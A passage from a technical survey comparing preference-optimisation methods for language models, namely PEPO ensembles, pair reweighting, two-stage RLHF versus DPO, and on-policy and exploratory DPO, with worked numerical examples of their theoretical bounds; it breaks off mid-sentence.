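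Each member minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta+\lambda)$, the DPO loss with an added offset $\lambda > 0$. With the offset, a member needs a smaller gap between the two implicit rewards to reach the same confidence about a pair. In the theory, $\lambda$ depends on the counts. If a response wins $w$ of $m$ comparisons against another, the response's estimated chance of winning is $w/(m+2)$, as if it had lost two more comparisons. One win out of one then counts as 33% instead of 100%. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$ for every pair, and changing this value made little difference.

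Most of the caution comes from the way PEPO combines the members:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the members' implicit rewards for a prompt on a common scale. Apart from this correction, a response is likely under $\pi_{\text{out}}$ only if every member assigns it a reasonably high probability.

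Suppose the data contain a single comparison in which a bad response B beat a good response A by luck. Because the parts are disjoint, only one member trains on it. Say this member gives B 60% of the time and A the other 40%, while two others, trained on many of A's wins over other responses, give B only 2% of the time. PEPO takes the minimum probability for each response, which is 40% for A and 2% for B, and after normalising it gives B about 5% of the time. Averaging the three policies would give B 21% of the time. If all three members had trained on the full data, all of them would have trained on the lucky win.

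The normalising constant is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for text. PEPO can still draw exact samples by rejection sampling. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the members' minimum probability for that response divided by the chosen member's probability for it. In the example, it accepts 42% of draws. The more the members' probabilities differ, the more attempts each accepted response takes.

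### What the PEPO theorem says about text

The theorem of Barla and colleagues applies when the sets of prompts $\mathcal{X}$ and responses $\mathcal{A}$ are finite and the method learns about each response separately. For any comparison policy, the shortfall in average reward minus the KL penalty is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\circ}\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{n}}.$$

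The coverage coefficient here refers to the true data source. Developers can run the algorithm without knowing either the source or the coefficient, whereas they would need to know the coefficient for χPO and DPO+SFT to have an equally good dependence on coverage. When $\beta$ is large, a second bound shrinks as $1/n$, but it uses the largest probability ratio instead of the average one.

The bound also grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. For text responses of 20 tokens, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is about $10^{94}$, so $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ is about $10^{188}$, which is too large for any data set to make the bound informative.

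The number of members in the theorem is equally unrealistic. It sets

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac{7}{2}\log\frac{|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

because the chance that the lowest of $L$ estimates is still too high falls only as $e^{-2L/7}$ for each pair of responses. For 60,000 prompts with 20-token responses and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 1,564 members, each trained on about 40 comparisons. The experiments used two to four. With three members, the theory guarantees a cautious estimate for a given pair only 58% of the time.

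The theory also differs from practice in two other ways. The analysis spreads repeated comparisons of the same two responses evenly across the members, but each UltraFeedback prompt comes with a single pair. Only one member sees that pair, and the others' behaviour on the prompt depends entirely on how they generalise. The proof also appears to assume that a member gives a low estimate to any pair it has not seen, although the loss does not determine such estimates. Because the members all start from the same reference policy, they may well drift towards the same responses outside the data, and taking the minimum corrects an error only when at least one member does not share it.

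The theorem is therefore best read as showing that, in a simple setting, disagreement between models trained on separate data can replace knowledge of the data source. Barla and colleagues present extending it to general policy classes as the main open question.

### PEPO on language models

Barla and colleagues also tracked PEPO and DPO over several epochs, using the same data and judge as in their comparison with χPO and adding a third model, Zephyr 7B. On all three models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell markedly. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, as long as its ensemble had at least three members for Llama 3.1 8B and two for Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. Barla and colleagues also report good results with Yi 34B. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse than the best checkpoint, which extends the finding of Rafailov and colleagues about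 held-out loss to somewhat larger models.

These curves probably overstate PEPO's advantage over DPO. Each ensemble member trains on only $1/L$ of the pairs in an epoch, so it makes $1/L$ as many updates as DPO. After three epochs, each member of a three-model ensemble has made as many updates as DPO makes in one. Some of PEPO's stability may come from less training, and a comparison at an equal number of updates would show whether it does.

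Comparing each method at its best epoch partly avoids this difficulty. By that measure, DPO+SFT reached 69.7% on Llama 3.1 and 72.4% on Mistral, below the results already given for PEPO and χPO. But Barla and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, applied the supervised loss to the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, to approximate the data source. Training a model to imitate rejected responses could easily make it worse, so the result is weak evidence about the usual version of DPO+SFT.

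Adding members to the ensemble does not always help. On Mistral and Zephyr, quality fell when the ensemble grew beyond its best size, because each member had fewer comparisons to learn from. A simulation with 20 responses to a single prompt showed the same trade-off. PEPO found the best response with every ensemble size tried, but it learned fastest with three members. The theorem would require 32 members for a 5% chance of failure.

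Training an ensemble takes about the same total computation per epoch as training one model, and developers can train the members in parallel. With four members on four GPUs, an epoch for the 8B model took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6. Generation takes more computation because every member has to evaluate each response.

Exact rejection sampling soon becomes impractical. As training continued, the members' probabilities diverged and the acceptance rate fell towards zero, so the sampler often reached its limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluating one model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 took around 80 hours on an A100 GPU. A looser rule, based on the members' average probability minus a multiple of their standard deviation, cut this to about 4 hours. For most experiments, the researchers used a more cautious method than exact sampling, taking the minimum separately at each token and renormalising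 over the vocabulary, which took about 1.25 hours. On Llama, rejection sampling with the looser rule gave the best win rates and ordinary DPO generated fastest, with the token-level method in between.

PEPO also does not produce a single set of weights. Barla and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore suitable only as the last stage of training, because another method cannot start from the combined policy.

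### Changing how much each pair counts

A third group of methods keeps one policy and one data set but changes the influence of individual pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight. The weight compares how likely the pair is under the current policy with how likely it is under the reference policy:

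$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the responses were sampled from the reference policy, the weighted average over recorded pairs estimates the loss on pairs that the current policy would generate. The weight can also differ between policies with the same DPO loss. For example, multiplying the preferred and rejected probabilities by 1.5 and 0.5 gives the same DPO loss as multiplying them by 0.15 and 0.05, but the weights, which are the products of these factors, are 0.75 and 0.0075. If training treats the weight as a constant within each update, a pair whose responses have both become improbable has almost no further effect on the policy.

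Over a long response, small differences per token can make the weight very large, so the method caps it. The cap reduces noise but biases the estimate. The paper reports less overoptimization than with the unweighted losses, especially when the KL penalty is weak. Reweighting still provides no information about responses that appear in no pair, because they contribute nothing to the weighted sum of losses.

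*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) distinguishes two errors that chance can cause in a small data set. A poor response may look good after a few lucky wins, or a good one may look poor after a few unlucky losses. The paper proposes POWER to address the first error. POWER uses a game like the one behind DPO+SFT but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term. It has a finite-sample guarantee of competing with the best policy the data cover.

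The second error needs a different remedy because pessimism would only make an unlucky response look worse, so the paper lets the labels change during training. If a pair has a soft label $q$ between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted preference is $\sigma(z)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-q$. Moving $q$ towards the model's own prediction shrinks the gradient, so an untrustworthy pair has little effect and the policy stays near its starting point on that pair. The combined method improved on DPO in the paper's chat benchmarks without harming mathematical reasoning. However, a label may disagree with the model because it is informative, and the method could then discount the pairs that would correct the model.

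ε-DPO, from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), adjusts $\beta$ for each pair. It estimates how the policy would rank the pair if training had used a slightly larger or smaller $\beta$, by extrapolating between the token scores of the current and reference policies. If a smaller $\beta$ would separate the two responses more clearly, it relaxes the penalty for that pair, and if a larger one would, it tightens it. Since training computes both sets of scores anyway, the check costs little. The paper reports clear gains over DPO on general chat benchmarks. But the rule measures how well the model separates recorded responses, not how well the data cover them, so a lucky win that the model has learned confidently could lead it to relax the penalty where caution is most needed.

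| Method | What it assumes about the data source | What it guarantees | Extra cost compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO+SFT | The preferred responses serve as a baseline; their probabilities are not needed | Single-policy guarantee if the reward class is convex | One more loss term and its weight |
| PEPO | Nothing beyond coverage of the comparison policy | Single-policy guarantee for finite sets of prompts and responses, vacuous for text | Several adapters, slower generation and no single final model |
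| Importance weighting | The reference policy wrote the responses | Before capping, the weighted loss estimates the loss on the policy's own pairs | A weight for each pair and a cap to choose |
| POWER with changing labels | The data cover the comparison policy | POWER competes with the best covered policy | Label updates and more settings to tune |
| ε-DPO | Nothing about who wrote the responses | No guarantee based on coverage | A small calculation for each pair |

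## Learning from the same comparisons with and without a reward model

Two-stage RLHF often produces a better policy than DPO, even when both learn from the same comparisons. It is not obvious why training a reward model first should help, because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons provide, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements. One possible reason is that rewards are simpler than policies, so they can be learned from fewer comparisons.

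### A reward with few relevant features

Shi and colleagues make this idea precise with responses of just two tokens, $a$ followed by $b$. Let $\psi(a)$ be a list of $d$ numerical features of the first token. The true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\,\big[\,w\cdot\psi(a) + v\cdot\psi(a) + u(b)\,\big],$$

where $u(b)$ is a single feature of the second token. The vector $w$ is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries differ from zero. The vector $v$ is dense, with mostly nonzero entries. The construction combines $v\cdot\psi(a)+u(b)$ into one feature of the whole response, and the reward model receives this feature with its correct weight already fixed. It therefore only has to learn the sparse vector $w$.

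A policy has to produce the tokens one at a time, and this changes what it must learn. Suppose the reference policy chooses $b$ independently of $a$. Once the policy has written $a$, the term $v\cdot\psi(a)$ raises the score of every possible second token equally, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The policy can act on it only when choosing the first token:

$$\pi^*(b\mid a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{u(b)}, \qquad \pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{(w+v)\cdot\psi(a)}.$$

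The first-token weights are now $w+v$, which is dense even though $w$ is sparse.

For example, take four features with $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0.3, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$. The reward model must learn one nonzero weight, while the policy must learn $(1.3, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$. With $\beta = 1$, a first token with features $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ has a reward of 1 itself and adds 0.8 to the reward of any response that starts with it. The policy must combine both amounts into a single preference for that token.

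The gap depends on this token-by-token structure. If the model treats each response as a single unit with its own features, the reward and the policy need the same weights, and Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of comparisons required.

### How large the advantage is

Shi and colleagues measure error as the mean squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps on the recorded pairs. For DPO, the error shrinks as $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For the reward model, the rate depends on how training exploits sparsity. An $\ell_0$ estimator finds the best fit with at most $k$ nonzero weights and has an error rate of $(k\log d)/n$. An $\ell_1$ estimator pushes small weights towards zero by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its guaranteed rate is only $\sqrt{(k\log d)/n}$.

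The table gives these rates for $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring all constant factors.

| Comparisons | Relevant features $k$ | DPO | Reward model, $\ell_0$ | Reward model, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 million | 10 | 0.009 | 0.00008 | 0.009 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00000009 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

With 100,000 comparisons and ten relevant features, the $\ell_0$ rate is about a hundred times better than DPO's. But a direct search for the best ten features would have to consider about $3\times10^{33}$ combinations. The $\ell_1$ estimator is practical to compute, but its rate is only about three times better than DPO's. It loses that advantage beyond roughly 1.1 million comparisons, because DPO's rate of $d/n$ falls faster than the $\ell_1$ rate, which falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

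A proof that DPO needs more data has to compare a lower bound on DPO's error with an upper bound on the reward model's. Shi and colleagues prove the lower bound only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, which is about a billion here. At 100,000 comparisons, the 0.1 for DPO is only an upper-bound rate, so its true error could be smaller. At a billion comparisons, the theorem does show that DPO's error is larger than the $\ell_0$ estimator's, although both are tiny by then. It never shows this for the $\ell_1$ estimator, whose apparent advantage over DPO ends at a much smaller $n$ than the lower bound requires.

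Shi and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policies fall short in average reward minus the KL penalty. At a billion comparisons, again ignoring constants, the lower bound for DPO is $d^2/n = 0.1$, and the upper bound for two-stage training with the $\ell_0$ estimator is $\sqrt{dk(\log d)/n}$, about 0.03. Beyond about 11 billion comparisons, DPO's lower bound falls below the two-stage upper bound, so the bounds no longer prove a gap. The lower bound also describes an extreme case, because its proof uses a vocabulary chosen to suit the learned policy's errors.

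Real rewards may not be sparse enough for these rates to matter much. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model on frozen features used 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. With 10,000 features, that is 420 to 750 relevant ones. In the last row of the table, which uses 500, the $\ell_0$ rate is only about twice as good as DPO's and the $\ell_1$ rate is worse.

The construction also favors the reward model by including the dense vector $v$ in its features, whereas the lower bound for DPO treats $w+v$ as entirely unknown. A learner that calculated $v$ from the features and the reference policy could subtract it and would then have only $k$ weights left to find. Ordinary DPO does not calculate $v$. Doing so would amount to calculating how much reward can follow each first token, which two-stage RLHF leaves to reinforcement learning.

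The theorem is therefore best read as showing that a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues argue that the same happens in longer responses, but they prove the separation only for two-token responses.

### When policies need more features than rewards

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the two methods without assuming sparsity. They consider finite sets of prompts and responses, rewards that are a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and policies whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features before normalisation. They measure the shortfall in average true reward. Leaving out coverage factors and the cost of the KL penalty itself, their bounds scale as follows:

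$$\text{two-stage RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Suppose both the reward and the policy have 10,000 features, with $\beta = 0.1$. At 100,000 comparisons, the rates are 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. At ten million, they are 0.03 and 0.01, so DPO now has the lower rate. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the advantage on small data sets and DPO on large ones.

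This conclusion is doubtful when the reward and the policy use the same features. Both methods then fit the same weights to the same comparisons, and with the same $\beta$ they return the same policy unless limits on the size of the weights change the result. When the policy is the same, the difference in rates must come from how the bounds are derived, so the apparent crossover at a million comparisons is of little use to a developer.

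The bounds are more informative when $d_R$ and $d_P$ differ. DPO's bound has $\beta$ in the denominator, so a very weak penalty makes the bound too large to be useful, while a strong penalty limits how much the policy can improve. Choosing $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ best balances the two and gives DPO a rate of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the reward has 10 features and the policy has 10,000, the rates at 100,000 comparisons are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO. Here the reward model is given the ten features that matter, whereas in the sparse construction it has to find them among 10,000.

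A small $\beta$ may also slow down DPO training. In the bounds of Nika and colleagues, the optimisation error after $t$ steps of gradient descent shrinks as $(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO and $(1-1/n)^t$ for reward modelling. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO needs about ten times as many steps as reward modelling to reduce its error by the same factor. But the bounds are better for DPO when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, as in the misspecified cases discussed earlier.

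### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a broader explanation that does not depend on counting features. For many tasks, judging a response is simpler than writing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. For example, a short list of checks may be enough to recognise a good summary but not to write one.

Their argument has three steps:

1. The true reward is simpler than the policy that is optimal for it.
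2. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. Reward modelling can therefore find a good reward from limited comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that is optimal for this simple reward. The whole procedure effectively searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent.

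They prove that, under suitable assumptions, two-stage training returns the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to this smaller set. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training finds simple rewards, so the second step relies on experience with neural networks. In principle, DPO could be restricted to the same set of policies, but the only known practical way to do that is to train a reward model first.

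This argument also explains how the two methods can differ in practice even though they are equivalent in theory under the conditions given earlier. It is easy to compute a policy's implicit reward from its probabilities, but turning a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO has to learn the solution to that problem from the comparisons.

### A comparison on summarisation

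Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on TL;DR summarisation with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both methods, to keep the optimiser the same, and changed only the training pairs. Ordinary DPO trained on the human comparisons. For the other method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and adding a single output layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a pair. This is a form of online DPO in which the labels come from a reward model rather than new human judgements.

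Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of training data. Training the finished DPO policy for another round with a reward model also helped more than a second epoch of ordinary DPO. To check that the policy was not merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the researchers computed an objective that combines the likelihood of the human comparisons with a KL penalty, and online DPO did better on that too.

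The comparison is unusually well controlled because both methods used the same human comparisons, starting model, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps, and the researchers put considerable effort into tuning ordinary DPO. However, the second method used more computation, since it also had to train a reward model and generate and score 25 summaries for every prompt. The result therefore shows that using a reward model can improve learning from a fixed set of comparisons, but not that it is the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

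### Rival explanations

The gap has several other possible causes, and Swamy and colleagues examined five of them.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test or argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model's labels add no new information about human preferences | Theoretical argument only |
| RLHF keeps the policy closer to the reference | Both methods used the same form of regularisation | The gap remained |
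| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Additional prompts nearly tripled the data for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | All comparisons used summaries from the starting model, with GPT-4o as the labeller | A reward-model round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Explicit and implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs and new samples | The explicit reward did better on both |

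The last result supports the rival explanation but does not establish its cause. The explicit reward model was more accurate even on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, so its advantage was not limited to unfamiliar responses. The researchers also trained a model that scored responses by summing token log-probabilities, as DPO does, but without a reference policy. Its accuracy fell between that of DPO and that of the explicit reward model. Both the token-by-token form and the reference policy therefore seem to make the reward harder to learn.

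The experiment with summaries from the starting model makes the first explanation more plausible. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, online DPO only roughly matched ordinary DPO. Here the original comparisons already contained the policy's own samples, so the reward model mostly relabelled similar summaries. This suggests that some of the 10-to-12-point gap came from the source of the responses. The argument that new samples add no information applies to an ideal learner, but a real network may still learn more in a fixed number of steps from text like its own current output.

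Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not conclusively ruled out any of these causes. They find that the generation-verification gap is consistent with all the results, whereas none of these causes explains all of the results.

### Removing the gap between judging and writing

If the explanation is right, a reward model should stop helping when judging is no longer simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues first looked for signs that judging summaries is simple by using reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

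They then tried to close the gap in two ways. In the first experiment, the models wrote summaries of only two words, so that the task required little planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results. Adding a round of training with a reward model after DPO now improved the win rate by at most about one point.

In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human-written summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. Calculating this score effectively requires knowing the human-written summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. A reward-model round again brought no improvement. An extra epoch of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the best possible result.

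Both outcomes match the prediction, which makes them the best evidence for the explanation. However, coverage theory is another plausible explanation for the smaller gap in the two-word experiment, because there are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones and a fixed number of comparisons covers them much better. The ROUGE-L experiment avoids this problem by keeping the summaries long, but it tests only one artificial reward.

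The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough human comparisons, because these would eventually determine the whole policy. Swamy and colleagues did not see the gap narrow in their data. They suggest that summarisation would need far more comparisons than TL;DR contains. This is possible, but it leaves the prediction untested.

### Other controlled comparisons

Shi and colleagues compared reward learning and DPO on smaller data sets by training GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same pairs, with three random seeds. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

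This result is consistent with the direction of the theory but is little evidence for its mechanism. The researchers trained the reward models with the ordinary loss rather than either of the sparse estimators from the theorem. They did little tuning, and they trained the reward model for the 9,000 safety comparisons for twice as many epochs to raise its training accuracy. The experiment also compares learned rewards rather than the policies that would result from them. A better reward model gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, but reinforcement learning can still overoptimize against it.

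Comparisons that use PPO for the second stage are also harder to make fair, because PPO has many more settings to tune. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that PPO generally does better, but only with additional techniques such as large batches and a slowly updated reference model. A developer who runs PPO without them may get worse results than with DPO. It is also unfair to compare PPO after months of tuning with DPO at its default settings.

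### What favours DPO

DPO's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the computation needed to train with PPO at four to eight times that of the direct methods. Even Swamy and colleagues' version, which avoids PPO, needs a reward model and many samples. A developer with plenty of comparisons and little computing power may reasonably prefer DPO, even if it uses each comparison less efficiently.

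DPO may also give more repeatable results than PPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to be more helpful in one run and less helpful in another, then subtracted one set of weight changes from the other to obtain a direction for helpfulness. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds and measured how similar the directions were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. They attribute the difference to noise in the reward model.

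The subtraction exaggerates the difference because it removes whatever the two runs have in common. Before subtraction, the PPO weight changes had similarities of 0.925 and 0.874 across seeds, compared with 0.998 and 0.999 for DPO. Weight changes that are consistent across seeds also don't guarantee good responses. The PPO-based directions balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better, although they tended to make the model overcautious.

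The choice of method may matter less than the quality of the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites experiments by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. These figures come from one set of models and data sets, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. But a developer with poor comparisons would probably gain more from replacing them than from adding a reward model.

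## Collecting new comparisons during training

Training on fixed comparisons can move a policy to responses that no comparison covers. A developer who can still obtain labels can address this directly by sampling responses from the policy during training and having them judged, as in on-policy DPO. Theorists seem at first to disagree about whether sampling from the policy is enough or whether the developer must also push it to try unusual responses.

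### On-policy DPO

The basic procedure repeats three steps:

1. Sample prompts and draw two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Ask a person or a model which response is better.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss.

Iterative DPO collects a large batch of response pairs in each round and runs only a few rounds, while other versions update after every pair. Some versions train only on the newest batch, and others train on all the pairs collected so far. Every version labels the new responses, unlike HyPO, which uses unlabelled samples to measure the policy's drift.

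The reference policy in the loss should stay the same throughout. If the developer replaces it with the latest policy after each round, and every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ then have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.02$, so the penalty weakens even though $\beta$ hasn't changed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* identifies this flaw in REBEL, a related method that fits differences between reward-model scores. REBEL's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version kept improving to 44.1%. These results are consistent with the argument, but differences this small could be noise.

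### How one batch improves the next

On-policy sampling can save labels because a better policy also produces more informative comparisons. *Coverage Improvement* proves this for policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ holds their weights. The target $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward under the KL penalty. Its weights lie within a distance $B$ of the starting policy's, and $B$ is about $1/\beta$ when rewards are of ordinary size.

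Coverage here depends on how much the features vary among a policy's responses. If a feature hardly varies, comparisons between those responses provide little information about its weight. One policy covers another with coefficient $C$ if the second policy's feature variance is at most $C$ times the first's in every direction. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coefficient needed for any policy within distance $r$ of the target to cover it. $C(r)$ equals 1 at $r = 0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$.

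After training on a batch of $n$ comparisons from a policy at distance $r$, the new distance $r'$ satisfies, up to other factors,

$$r'^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r)}{n}.$$

A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still. The table shows the bound for $B = 5$ and batches of 22,026 comparisons, with $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and all other factors set to 1.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
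|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.0069 |

Three rounds use about 66,000 comparisons. If the starting policy had generated all the responses being compared, the coefficient would have stayed at 22,026 and the bound on the distance would be 0.58. Reducing the bound to 0.0069 using only the starting policy's responses would take about 470 million comparisons.

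The batches have to be large enough for the first update to help. With 500 comparisons per batch, the first bound would be 6.6, which is larger than the starting distance, so the argument would fail at the first round. With large enough batches, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

If $C$ is the starting coefficient $C(B)$ and $\varepsilon$ is the final distance we want, on-policy DPO needs about $\max(B^2/\varepsilon^2,\; C\log(B/\varepsilon))$ comparisons in total. For methods that only use samples from the starting policy, the lower bound mentioned earlier is of order $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. When $\varepsilon$ is small, poor initial coverage therefore increases the number of comparisons much more for these methods, because $C$ multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\log(B/\varepsilon)$.

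The lower bound uses a starting policy that almost always gives the same response and a target that gives many responses about equally often. Suppose there are ten responses and the starting policy makes one of them $e^{10}$ times as likely as each of the others. Only about one pair in 1,200 then contains two different responses, and the rest provide no information. This rate applies to an offline learner's whole data set. Once an on-policy learner has moved close to the target, about nine in ten of its new pairs are informative.

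The table omits large factors. With ten features, $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 10$, the explicit constant in the bound is at least 28 million, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose a batch size. The theorem also assumes fixed features, a policy class that contains the target, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The theory gives some guidance on how to spread labels over rounds. If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, using a large first batch, progressively smaller ones and then a large final batch takes fewer labels in total than using equal batches. A variant in *Coverage Improvement* draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution chosen to make the features vary as much as possible. It needs only two rounds, and its bound does not depend on initial coverage. However, computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for text,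 because it requires a separate optimisation over all possible responses for every prompt.

### A response that sampling never finds

Sampling from the current policy fails if a good response is so rare that it never appears. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a case with one prompt and two responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and an ordinary one with a reward of 0.5. The starting policy gives the good response with probability $\epsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The learner chooses only between the starting policy and the optimal policy.

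In the first round, both sampled responses are almost certainly the ordinary one. Comparing a response with itself gives a DPO loss of $\log 2$ under every policy, so the loss doesn't favour either candidate. If the learner keeps the starting policy, the second round is just like the first. The chance of never seeing the good response is still about 37% after $1/(2\epsilon)$ comparisons, which is

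$$\tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}.$$

This is only 6 comparisons at $\beta = 0.05$, but 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$. Offline DPO fails in the same way because both methods end up with samples from the starting policy.

The construction makes the good response rarer as $\beta$ shrinks. For a fixed starting policy, the wait for the good response depends only on how often that policy gives it, and $\beta$ determines which rare responses are worth finding. Here the KL penalty for always giving the good response is $\beta\log(1/\epsilon) = 1/8$, well below the reward gain of nearly 0.5. With a larger $\beta$, a response this rare might not be worth its penalty. The example also assumes that ties are broken against the learner, as in the four-response example for χPO.

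This failure is consistent with the fast convergence of on-policy DPO. In the two-response case, the convergence theorem requires batches of at least about $1/\epsilon$ comparisons, because the features hardly vary under the starting policy. A batch that large would probably contain the good response. On-policy DPO learns quickly once the first batch includes the responses that matter, but it does not make them appear sooner.

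### Adding optimism to the loss

Xie and colleagues propose exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which changes on-policy DPO in two ways. In each round, it takes one response from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the starting policy. It then trains on all the pairs so far with an extra term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

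The coefficient $\alpha$ is positive, so minimising the extra term lowers the probability of the starting policy's responses and leaves more for other responses. DPO+SFT, the cautious method for fixed data, subtracts the log-probability of baseline responses and so raises their probability.

To see why lowering these probabilities amounts to optimism, rearrange the formula for the implicit reward:

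$$\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}.$$

The left-hand side is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve on the prompt. For a given reward $r(x,\tilde y)$, this value is larger when $\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ is smaller. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, XPO therefore picks one whose implicit reward makes this value high, while DPO+SFT picks one whose implicit reward makes it low.

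In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, the first comparison still gives both candidate policies a DPO loss of $\log 2$. But the log-probability of the ordinary response is about 0 under the starting policy and about −37.5 under the optimal one, so any positive $\alpha$ selects the optimal policy. The next round compares the good response with the ordinary one, and the good response wins 62% of the time.

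If the guess were wrong and the rare response had a reward of 0, that response would lose 62% of its comparisons with the ordinary one. Training would collect these comparisons because the optimistic policy samples the rare response. With a small enough $\alpha$, the losses would soon outweigh the extra term and training would move the policy back.

With fixed data, a learner that wrongly favoured the bad rare response in the four-response example would keep giving it, because no new comparison would reveal the mistake. When new comparisons are collected during training, a cautious learner may never discover that a rarely compared response is excellent, because it avoids all such responses. Optimism is therefore more suitable than caution when the learner can still collect comparisons, but not when the data is fixed.

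### What the XPO theorem depends on

With $T$ comparisons, Xie and colleagues prove that the best policy XPO finds falls short of the optimal one, in reward minus the KL penalty, by at most about

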